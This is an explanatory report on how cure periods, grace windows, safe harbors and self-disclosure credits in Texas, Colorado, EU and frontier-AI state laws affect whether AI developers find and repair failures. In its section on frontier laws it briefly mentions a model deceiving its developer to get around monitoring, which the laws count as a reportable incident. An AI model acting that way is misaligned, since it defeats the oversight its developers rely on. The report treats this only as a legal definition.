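# Cure periods, grace windows and safe harbors in AI rules, and whether they lead developers to find and fix failures

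## How cure periods, grace windows and safe harbors differ

Cure periods, grace windows and safe harbors are legal provisions that spare a company some or all of the penalty for breaking a rule. They are common in American privacy and environmental regulation, and legislators have now included them in AI laws. Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions, which covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, gives a company sixty days to fix a violation before the state can sue. The European Union has postponed most of its duties for "high-risk" AI systems by sixteen months. Supporters expect such leniency to help reveal failures and get them fixed, while critics expect companies to do nothing until someone complains.

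Who is right depends largely on the kind of leniency, and people use the names loosely. Four questions help distinguish cure periods, grace windows and safe harbors: what starts the clock, who has to find the failure, what the law forgives, and whether the protection expires.

### The four devices

A *cure period* is a set time after a regulator's notice in which a company can fix a violation and avoid a penalty. In Colorado, the attorney general must send a notice before suing if a cure seems possible, and the company then has sixty days to fix the violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the act. The bill as introduced in the Colorado General Assembly (2026) counts those days from when the company receives the notice. The company doesn't have to find the violation itself, because the regulator has already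 found it. If the company fixes it in time, it avoids the whole penalty, which can reach $20,000 per violation. Companies that break the act knowingly or repeatedly have no right to the sixty days, the National Law Review reports, and for everyone else the right ends on 1 January 2030.

Lawyers call such an expiry date a sunset. *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws*, a 2023 guide from the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), a trade group, explains that businesses deserve some patience while they learn a new law but should later comply without waiting for an enforcement letter. Five states set their mandatory privacy cure periods to expire between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025). The NAI guide also distinguishes a *right* to cure, which the regulator must honor, from an *opportunity* to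 cure, which the regulator may grant or withhold. Colorado's version falls between the two because the attorney general judges whether a cure is possible.

A *grace window* is a period after a law passes or takes effect during which its duties or penalties do not yet apply. It starts on a set date, whether or not anyone has found a failure, and is meant to expire. One such window closed on 2 December 2026 for providers of generative AI systems that were on the EU market before 2 August. They must now mark their output as AI-generated in machine-readable form or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

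The closing date of a grace window can move. The EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, calls this a delay of the Act's biggest deadline. Colorado went further and in 2026 replaced the broader AI act it had passed in 2024, before anyone had implemented it, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) recounts in *A view from DC*. A company that had ignored the 2024 act would therefore have lost nothing.

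Businesses sometimes ask for both a grace period and a chance to cure violations. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado for twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or else a grace period from enforcement. Crenshaw was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and also asked for a notice-and-cure mechanism in the rules if the state cannot legally grant a binding extension. The extra months would help every company the rules cover, including those with nothing wrong, while the cure mechanism would help only the companies the state catches. The attorney general had offered something weaker than either, a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this does not bind future enforcement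 decisions.

A *safe harbor* protects a company from liability or penalty as long as it meets stated conditions, usually by following a recognized standard. Tennessee's privacy law, for example, gives an affirmative defense, which the accused company must raise and prove, to businesses that follow the privacy framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. NAI points out that this protection exists outside the cure period. It depends on how the company was conducting itself, regardless of who found the failure or when. It has no fixed time limit and lasts as long as the company follows the standard and the legislature leaves the provision unchanged.

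The last device, the *self-disclosure credit*, reduces or waives the penalty for a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation. The best-known example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy, which *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets out in its revised form. The company has 21 days from discovery to report the violation in writing and 60 days from discovery to correct it, although EPA can shorten the 60-day limit or extend it for a difficult repair. Discovery is the day on which anyone who runs, works for or represents the company first has good, objective grounds to think it may have broken the law.

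The company also loses the credit if, before it reports the violation, a government inspection has begun, a citizens' group has given notice of a lawsuit, a third party has complained, or a whistleblower has told the authorities, or if a regulator was about to discover the violation anyway. Violations found through monitoring that the law already required do not qualify either.

EPA splits a penalty into two parts. One recovers what the company gained by not complying, such as the money it saved by putting off an investment. The other, called "gravity-based," is the punishment. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the gravity-based part. The first condition is that an audit or a working compliance system uncovered the violation. A company that meets only the other eight has the gravity-based part cut by 75%. In both cases EPA may still collect the gain, though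 it may waive an insignificant amount. The policy has no expiration date, and EPA (2021) was still offering the full waiver on the same nine conditions two decades later. However, the policy is guidance and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

### One failure under each device

In an invented example, a company sells a model that scores job applicants, and since 1 March a flaw has made it score older applicants too low. The company learns of the flaw 184 days later, on 1 September, from its own test in one version of the example and from a regulator's notice in the other. The law forbids such scoring, and the full penalty would be $1 million, made up of $200,000 to recover what the company saved by putting off age testing and $800,000 as punishment. The cure period follows Colorado's terms, and the credit follows the EPA's. The law is in force throughout, except under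 the grace window, where its duties begin on the following 1 January.

| Device | The company's own test finds the flaw | The regulator's notice reveals the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cure period | No deadline, no duty to report, nothing to pay unless the regulator acts later | Repair by 31 October, nothing to pay |
| Grace window | Nothing to pay; the model must comply from 1 January | The same, since there is no violation yet to put in a notice |
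| Safe harbor | Nothing to pay if the company can prove it followed the standard | The same |
| Self-disclosure credit | Report by 22 September, repair by 31 October, pay $200,000 (or $400,000 if the discovery was luck) | No credit, pay $1 million |

The cure period starts only with a notice, so a company that finds its own flaw has no repair deadline and gains nothing by telling the regulator. But the company has known about the flaw since 1 September, and a regulator that learned in December that it was still unrepaired could call the violation a knowing one and skip the sixty days. A competitor that had the same flaw but had never tested for it would still get the sixty days. If the notice comes first, a company that finishes its repair on 31 October pays nothing and keeps the $200,000 it saved.

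The credit puts a price on who finds the flaw. If the test was part of a regular audit program, the company pays back its $200,000 gain and no more. If an engineer stumbled on the flaw, it also pays a quarter of the punishment, another $200,000. Either way it does much better than the $1 million it would owe after the regulator's notice. It must also remedy the harm, which for a hiring model would presumably mean going back to the people it had wrongly marked down. A hiring law that copied the policy would face an awkward choice here, because EPA refuses credit for violations that cause serious actual harm. Half a year of lost job offers might well qualify. (As of 2000, EPA had never used that ground to turn a company away.)

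Whether a safe harbor protects a company depends on what the standard requires. If it requires monthly comparisons of scores across age groups, a company that first noticed the problem in September was probably not following it, and the defense fails. If it requires only a written risk policy and a named person in charge, the company may keep its protection through all 184 days of bad scores. With a grace window, only the dates matter. If the window had closed on 1 June instead, the company would be liable for June, July and August but not for earlier months.

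The company could cure its violation of Colorado's AI act within sixty days and still lose a discrimination case over the applicants' scores. The act covers documentation, notices to consumers, correction of data and human review. It leaves discrimination claims to older state laws, under which both developers and the businesses that use their systems can be liable, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. The flaw might not violate the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, since that law forbids discrimination only when it is intentional.

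### Searching for failures and repairing them

Leniency may make companies search for failures they do not yet know about, and it may make them repair known failures faster. Debates about leniency often conflate these two effects, although a provision can do well on one and badly on the other.

In the hiring case, a company that took the full sixty days after 1 September would leave the flaw in place for 244 days. Halving the repair time would cut that by 30 days. A monthly test that caught the flaw on 1 April would cut it by 153 days, even if the repair were no quicker. The case is invented and another failure would give other numbers, but when a flaw is hard to notice from outside, most of the harm is likely to come before anyone knows about it.

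A cure period directly affects only repair, because it begins after someone else has found the failure. It can affect searching only through companies' expectations. A company might search harder to avoid receiving a notice, or search less because being caught now carries less of a penalty. The EPA policy treats repair and searching separately. It sets a 60-day limit for repair, and it rewards systematic searching with a full waiver instead of a 75% reduction, a difference worth $200,000 to the hiring company.

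The difference also affects what we can learn from a statistic. If 95 of 100 companies fixed the problem within the period after a notice, we would have good evidence about repair but would learn almost nothing about failures that no regulator or customer had spotted. To learn about searching, we need to count the failures that companies found before anyone complained, and preferably record how serious they were, since a company can fill its disclosures with minor failures such as late paperwork. Privacy cure notices mainly provide evidence on repair. So do disclosure deadlines in software security, the dates on which whoever found a flaw will publish it whether or not the maker has fixed it. EPA's policy is a better source of evidence on searching.

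"Safe harbor" can also mean protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbors for third-party evaluators, which would protect people who test a developer's system from outside but give the developer no relief from penalties. The two kinds of protection can conflict. Under terms like EPA's, the company would lose its credit if a researcher reported the hiring flaw to the regulator before the company did, though it is less clear that it would if the researcher wrote privately to the company instead.

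AI laws are too new to show how companies will respond to leniency; the duties in Colorado's act, for example, begin only on 1 January 2027. One view is that companies will look for failures and fix them if they can admit them without a heavy penalty. A second is that leniency encourages companies to wait, because a company that can still escape the penalty after a complaint has little reason to spend money before one. A third is that the effect depends on the threat of enforcement, because a company that expects never to be caught has no reason to seek leniency.

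## Second chances in AI laws now on the books

Texas and Colorado regulate many kinds of AI product, and both let most companies repair a violation after the attorney general points it out. California, New York and Illinois regulate only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and give them no right to cure. The European Union mostly gives companies more time before a duty begins. Among these laws, only the Texas act now protects a company for discovering its own violation, even if the company repairs nothing.

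### Texas: sixty days after a notice

The Texas act took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its bans on private companies depend on intent. A company may not, for example, develop a system that intentionally aims to incite self-harm. Only the attorney general can sue, though a licensing agency can add its own sanctions, including a fine of up to $100,000, after a finding of violation and a recommendation from the attorney general. The statute that the Texas Legislature passed lays out the path to a lawsuit:

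1. A consumer complains through an online form that the attorney general must provide.
2. The attorney general may then issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. It can cover the system's purpose, data and outputs, the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, its known limitations, and the company's monitoring after release.
3. If the attorney general determines that the company has violated the act, a written notice must follow, naming the provisions at issue.
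4. Before the 60th day after the notice, the company can cure the violation and send the attorney general a written statement. The statement must confirm that the company has cured the violation, has supplied documents showing how, and has made any changes to its internal policies that are necessary to reasonably prevent further violations.
5. If the company has done all this, the attorney general may not sue. Otherwise a lawsuit can begin on the 60th day.

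For a notice dated 1 March, the 60th day is 30 April, so the repair and the paperwork must both be complete by 29 April. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* points out that fixing the fault named in the notice may not be enough, because the policy changes must guard against further violations in general. The law firm also says it is unclear whether the attorney general can issue a demand without a complaint. If a complaint is required, a failure that nobody outside the company has noticed, however serious, is unlikely to start an investigation under the act.

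A timely cure blocks the whole lawsuit, including any injunction and the state's claim for its legal costs. Unlike Colorado, Texas makes no exception for companies that broke the law knowingly or have done so before, and its cure right never expires. In principle, a company could use it for each new violation.

A company that does not cure its violations owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each one the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers uncurable. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. Breaking the promises in the written statement carries the same $10,000 to $12,000 penalty as a curable violation.

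For a large developer, the daily amount is probably the one that matters. At that rate, a 100-day violation would cost between $200,000 and $4 million, though the act does not specify whether days before the notice count. It also does not specify how to count violations, so a company that unlawfully used the face scans of 1,000 people may have committed one violation or 1,000.

The act does not define "curable" either, and it is unclear what would count as a cure for a trained model. The notice requirement covers uncurable violations too, so the attorney general must wait sixty days even when no repair could protect the company.

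### The Texas defense for companies that discover a violation

A separate clause protects companies that discover their own violations. A court may not hold a company liable under the act if the company discovers the violation in any of these ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave;
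- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework.

The act names one such framework, the generative AI profile that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. A company must follow such a framework to rely on an internal review, but following it gives no protection under this clause if the company never discovers the violation. A company that finds the violation by red-teaming doesn't need to follow any framework.

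The defense is a generous but loosely drafted incentive to search for violations. The act requires only that the company "discovers" the violation, not that it repairs it, tells the state, or finds it before anyone complains. An angry customer's email seems to count as feedback from a person who believes a violation has occurred, so a company that never tested anything could try to claim the defense after reading one. A court might well reject that claim, but the act's wording gives the company an argument for it.

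Testing is also poorly suited to finding most violations of the act, because tests show what a system does and most of the bans depend on what the company meant it to do. If a red team gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm, it has found a serious failure, but not a violation unless the company intended that result. So the defense may matter least for accidental failures, which are what testing is best at finding. The act's rules on biometric data are an exception, since a company can break them by collecting or keeping face scans improperly, and an internal review could plausibly uncover that.

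Two other provisions reduce the legal risk of testing. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed, so a company can find problems before release without being penalized under the act. A company is also not liable when someone else uses its system in a way the act forbids.

Texas also set up a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test AI systems with the state's permission while exempt from certain other laws. The Texas Department of Information Resources runs it. An applicant must describe the system, assess its benefits and its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how it would limit any harm during the test, and prove that it complies with federal AI law. An approved test can last up to 36 months, or longer if the department sees good cause.

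During the test, the state cannot punish the company for violating a law it has waived. The state cannot waive the AI act's own bans, so the sandbox mainly helps companies that would otherwise need a license or would violate older regulations. In return, participants report every quarter on the system's performance, how it mitigates risks, and feedback from consumers and others affected. No other form of leniency in the Texas act requires companies to keep reporting to the state on how their systems perform.

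### Colorado: from a reward for discovery to a cure period

Colorado's 2024 act (SB 24-205) contained a stricter version of the Texas defense. A company had an affirmative defense only if it discovered *and cured* a violation as a result of adversarial testing, internal review, or feedback it had encouraged users or deployers to give. It also had to comply with NIST's AI risk management framework or a comparable one.

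The 2024 act also required companies to notify the attorney general of known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination by their systems, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Together, these rules came fairly close to the EPA's self-disclosure credit, although notifying the attorney general was a separate duty and not a condition of the defense.

Colorado repealed the act before any company could use the defense. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before its start date in February 2026. They could not agree on a new version in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session that year they only moved the start date to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, 47 days before the act was due to begin. Ropes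 & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the replacement law drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

The repeal removed the discover-and-cure defense and left companies with the sixty-day cure period. Colorado has moved from rewarding companies that find a violation themselves to rewarding those that respond quickly once the state has found it. Companies that knowingly break the new act can lose the sixty days, but the state must show that the violation was knowing, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. That will be hard if the company has kept few records of its tests.

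The new act is due to start on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes how xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado, arguing that the 2024 act was unconstitutional, and how the federal government joined the suit. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court order halting enforcement also covers the new act. The order gives xAI 28 days after the state completes its rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, and the halt lasts until 14 days after the court decides.

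The attorney general must issue the rules by 1 January. If they are issued that day, xAI could file its motion as late as 29 January, and the halt in enforcement would last until at least 12 February, even if the court ruled immediately. A contested motion would presumably take much longer. This gives companies a kind of grace window, though a less secure one than a date in a statute, because the duties may begin in January even if enforcement does not. Several law firms have advised companies to prepare for the January date anyway, according to LawFuel.

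### The European Union: later dates and exemptions for older systems

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved several start dates.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining duties; Commission fines for providers of general-purpose models |
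| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
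| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement took legal effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the duties for high-risk uses would have started. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their national authorities. Companies can reasonably complain about having to meet a standard nobody has written. However, the extension does not require them to test their systems in the meantime, so a company that does nothing until late 2027 gets the same extra time as one that starts testing now.

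Systems already on the market get even more generous treatment. A high-risk system that a company sells before its start date is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. If a company has lawfully sold a single unit of a given type and model by then, it can keep selling units of that model without new obligations or certification. This exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities.

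The exemption for older systems could discourage repairs. Suppose a company learns in 2028 that its older hiring system scores some applicants unfairly. A small correction may leave the exemption intact, but a redesign that counts as a significant change would subject the system to the full set of duties, including a formal assessment of conformity with the Act. The company would then have a reason to choose the smaller fix or none. How often this happens will depend on what regulators treat as "significant" and how long an AI product can stay competitive without a redesign. The exemption may not last long for software that its maker updates every few months.

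Providers of general-purpose models could get a different kind of leniency by signing the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts to help providers comply with the Act. For a year from 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Office would not treat a signatory as violating the Act merely because it had not yet implemented every commitment, according to the European Commission's *Q&A on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office would assume good faith and work with the company toward full compliance. Since the Commission planned to begin fining providers only in August 2026, signatories gained mostly reassurance, but this still gave them a reason to sign before they had everything in place.

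Signatories keep a milder advantage now that the year is over. The European Commission explains in its general guidance that it concentrates on monitoring whether they follow the code, and that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that part. There is no deadline for signing. The code is not a full safe harbor, because following it does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act, as the preamble to the Omnibus confirms.

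The Omnibus also lets some companies settle a case by promising to comply. The procedure covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as those built into very large online platforms. Once the AI Office has opened an investigation, the company can offer commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete or misleading information.

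This resembles a cure period because it begins after the regulator becomes suspicious, but the company has no right to it. The AI Office can reject the offer, order repairs by a deadline and also impose a fine, so repairing the violation does not necessarily cancel the penalty. Breaking a binding commitment can bring a further fine, plus daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A company also has little chance of escaping a penalty by keeping quiet until the time limit passes, because the AI Office has five years to act, and for a continuing violation those years start only when the violation stops.

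The new ban on intimate images comes closest to making a provider's protection depend on repairing failures. It covers systems built to produce such images. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that the provider observes or that others report. A provider that blocks one method of getting such images out of its model and then ignores reports of another could fall under the ban. The ban sets no fixed number of days for the repair, and the provider doesn't have to wait for a notice before starting it.

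### California, New York and Illinois: reporting without a cure right

The three state laws on frontier AI share much of their wording. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

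California's act has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed an act on 6 July 2026 that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

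None of the three laws requires the attorney general to send a notice before suing a developer for failing to report an incident or follow its framework. They also don't waive the penalty if the developer has since fixed the problem.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
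| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Duties that an equivalent federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

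These laws leave less need for a second chance than the Texas act does, because an incident is not in itself a violation. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) penalizes a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. If a large developer loses control of a model and someone dies, the developer may owe no penalty under the act if it followed its framework and reported the incident on time. It could still face lawsuits under other laws, which the act does not change.

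The reporting deadlines do encourage developers to act quickly once they know something. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72 hours when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so managers cannot delay the deadline by declining to reach a formal conclusion. California starts its clock when the developer discovers the incident but doesn't define "discovering", which leaves more room for argument. In all three states, a developer can file a report before finishing its investigation and amend it later.

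But none of these deadlines starts running until the developer learns of the incident. A company that monitors its models poorly will find out later, or perhaps never, without missing a deadline. The pressure to look for incidents comes from other parts of the laws. Every three months by default, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California and Illinois also require them to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on these risks, and to share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

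The framework can also make a developer look for failures, although the developer writes most of its content. The law lists the topics, such as how the company uses outside evaluators, and penalizes a developer for breaking its own commitments. This rewards cautious drafting, because a company that promises weekly tests and skips some could owe a penalty, while one that promised only "appropriate" testing would be harder to catch. A developer that can no longer keep a promise may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change does not excuse earlier lapses, but the developer can make it instead of going back and doing the tests.

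The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests makes sense, since developers might run fewer of them if they had to report every bad result to the state. But it also means that the authorities will hear little about failures that developers catch early.

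The good-faith exception protects honest mistakes in what developers tell the public. All three acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that calls a model safe and later discovers a dangerous flaw does not owe a penalty for the earlier claim if it had good grounds at the time, and testing would help it show that it did. Repeating the claim after learning of the flaw would be hard to defend as good faith. The exception covers only statements, so it does not protect a developer that reports an incident late or ignores its own framework.

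Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but filing one does not give a developer immunity. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each report goes to the state's emergency agency and to the attorney general, the official who can sue. If a report reveals that the developer did not follow its framework, nothing in the act stops the state from penalizing the developer for it. Protection for developers that report and correct failures exists only in proposals such as the FRONTIER Act.

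All three states also allow a developer to satisfy certain duties by following a federal rule instead. The state must first designate the rule, which must be at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting, and the developer must then declare that it will follow it. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, and New York also requires copies of the federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule requires similar independent audits. This safe harbor is modest because it only spares developers duplicate paperwork, and a developer that breaks the federal rule also violates state law.

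Illinois gives large developers until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor, a year after the rest of the act takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies that become large developers later get 90 days to start the audits if that gives them more time. The extra year helps little if a company also operates in California and New York, where it must have a framework anyway, though the audit requirement is new.

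Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The act does not require the developer to adopt the recommendations, and it offers no protection to a developer that does. Still, a company that expects an audit has good reason to find and fix problems beforehand.

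One smaller penalty in Illinois depends on how quickly a company corrects an error. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and the state can charge them $1,000 for each day they leave false information in it uncorrected. That amount is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

### Enforcement so far

Little enforcement has been made public, largely because the laws are so recent. The Colorado, New York and Illinois acts have not yet taken effect. As of early December 2026, no penalty under the Texas or California act appears to have been made public, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August.

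In Texas, the attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to put the complaint form online, eight months after the act took effect. If a consumer had complained that day and the attorney general had sent a notice the same day, the state could not have sued before 31 October. A long period without lawsuits would be hard to interpret, because the act does not require the state to publish the notices or the companies' statements. Companies may be quickly curing violations after receiving notices, or the attorney general may not be sending any.

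Other laws should produce better evidence. The EU's AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and violations, with the companies' names. California's emergency services office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, beginning on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. The state summaries will be anonymous and need not show whether a developer discovered the incident itself or heard about it from someone else.

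### The provisions by type

No provision now in force is a self-disclosure credit. Colorado's repealed defense was the nearest to one.

| Type | Provision | What the company must do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure period | Texas, 60 days after notice | Repair, document the repair and change policies where necessary | No end date |
| Cure period | Colorado 2026 act, 60 days after notice | Repair; unavailable for knowing or repeated violations | 1 January 2030 |
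| Similar to a cure period, at the regulator's discretion | EU binding commitments | Offer commitments that the AI Office accepts | No end date |
| Grace window | EU high-risk duties | Nothing until the duties begin | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Grace window | EU high-risk systems already on the market | Avoid significant design changes | No end date; 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities |
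| Grace window | EU general-purpose models already on the market | Nothing until the duties begin | 2 August 2027 |
| Grace window | EU code signatories in the first year | Sign the code and work toward full compliance | Ended 2 August 2026 |
| Grace window | Illinois framework and audit | Nothing until the duties begin | 1 January 2028 |
| Safe harbor | Texas sandbox | Get approval and report every quarter | After 36 months, unless extended |
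| Safe harbor | California, New York and Illinois, good-faith statements | Have reasonable grounds for the statement | No end date |
| Safe harbor | California, New York and Illinois, equivalent federal rule | Declare and meet a rule that the state has designated | When the state or the developer withdraws |
| Partial safe harbor | EU code of practice | Follow the code | No end date |
| Defense for discovery | Texas | Discover the violation in one of the listed ways; no repair or report required | No end date |
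| Affirmative defense for discovery and cure | Colorado 2024 act | Discover and cure the violation, and follow a risk framework | Repealed before it took effect |

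## The case that leniency gets failures found and fixed

The argument for leniency starts with the point that a company can usually inspect itself more cheaply than a regulator can, because it has the records, the equipment and the staff who know where things go wrong. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, cite the oil company Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four Texas facilities. An inspector on an occasional visit could check very few of them. AI developers have a similar advantage. They can run a model thousands of times before releasing it, while a state attorney general may know only what consumers complain about.

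But what a company finds can be used against it. The Coors Brewing Company did a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and disclosed that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, it would never have known about otherwise. Even if a company keeps its findings to itself, inspectors can find the documents and employees can leak them. In Texas, the attorney general can demand an AI company's evaluation metrics.

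Punishment can discourage companies from looking for their own wrongdoing if looking makes them more likely to be punished. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, studied this problem in companies that are criminally liable for what their employees do. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, later distinguished preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse, make wrongdoing harder without changing the chance that the authorities catch the company. Policing measures, such as taping brokers' calls with customers, make wrongdoing more likely to be discovered.

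A company that must pay for every detected violation has a clear reason to prevent violations, for example by locking a warehouse. It has less clear reason to record calls, because recordings deter some misconduct but also provide evidence of any that still happens. If the added liability outweighs the benefit of deterrence, the company is better off not recording. A heavier fine may not change that, because it raises both the benefit of deterring misconduct and the liability from recording it. Similarly, testing an AI model before release can prevent a violation, while testing it afterwards may reveal one that has been going on for months.

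Supporters of leniency conclude that the law should forgive what a company finds, reports and fixes, so that looking is no longer dangerous.

### What the company pays

Suppose a model already on the market has a failure that breaks the law. Searching for the failure would cost the company $20,000 and fixing it $50,000. The fine is $1 million. If the company does nothing, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will detect the failure, and the company will then have to pay for both the fine and the repair. If the company searches, the chance that a regulator will discover the past violation rises to 50% because of the company's records, even after the repair.

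| What the company does | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.1 × ($1 million + $50,000) | $105,000 |
| Searches and fixes, with no leniency | $20,000 + $50,000 + 0.5 × $1 million | $570,000 |
| Searches, fixes and reports, with a full waiver | $20,000 + $50,000 | $70,000 |

Without leniency, the company waits instead of searching, and the failure stays in place nine times out of ten. A full waiver makes searching the cheapest choice.

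The incriminating records are only part of the problem. Even if searching left the chance of detection at 10%, searching and fixing would still cost $170,000, because the repair doesn't reduce the fine for past violations. If a quiet repair ended all liability, the company would pay only $70,000 and would need no leniency. The case for a waiver is therefore strongest when the company remains liable after the repair, as it would if its hiring model had already unfairly rejected applicants.

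The example also assumes there is a failure to find, but a real company pays for the search without knowing whether there is one. Under a full waiver, finding a failure saves it $55,000, the difference between the $105,000 average cost of waiting and the $50,000 repair. Spending $20,000 on the search is then worthwhile only if the chance of a failure is above about 36%. Below that, even with a full waiver, the company would need another reason to test, such as a legal duty or a demanding customer.

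### A lower fine for those who confess

In the best-known economic model of self-reporting, violators who come forward still pay a fine. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose setting it at about what violators would pay on average if they kept quiet. For a violator facing a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, that is $100,000.

To see why this helps, suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 companies, and breaking a rule is profitable for 200 of them despite the risk of the fine. The regulator inspects 100 companies at random, at $9,000 each, and catches about 20 of the 200. It then offers any violator that confesses a fine of $100,000 or slightly less. All 200 accept, and the regulator inspects a tenth of the remaining 800.

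Breaking the rule still costs about $100,000 on average, so the same 200 companies break it and the other 800 comply. The regulator collects about $20 million in fines either way, but it now makes 80 inspections instead of 100, which saves $180,000. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known amount instead of facing a small chance of a ruinous one.

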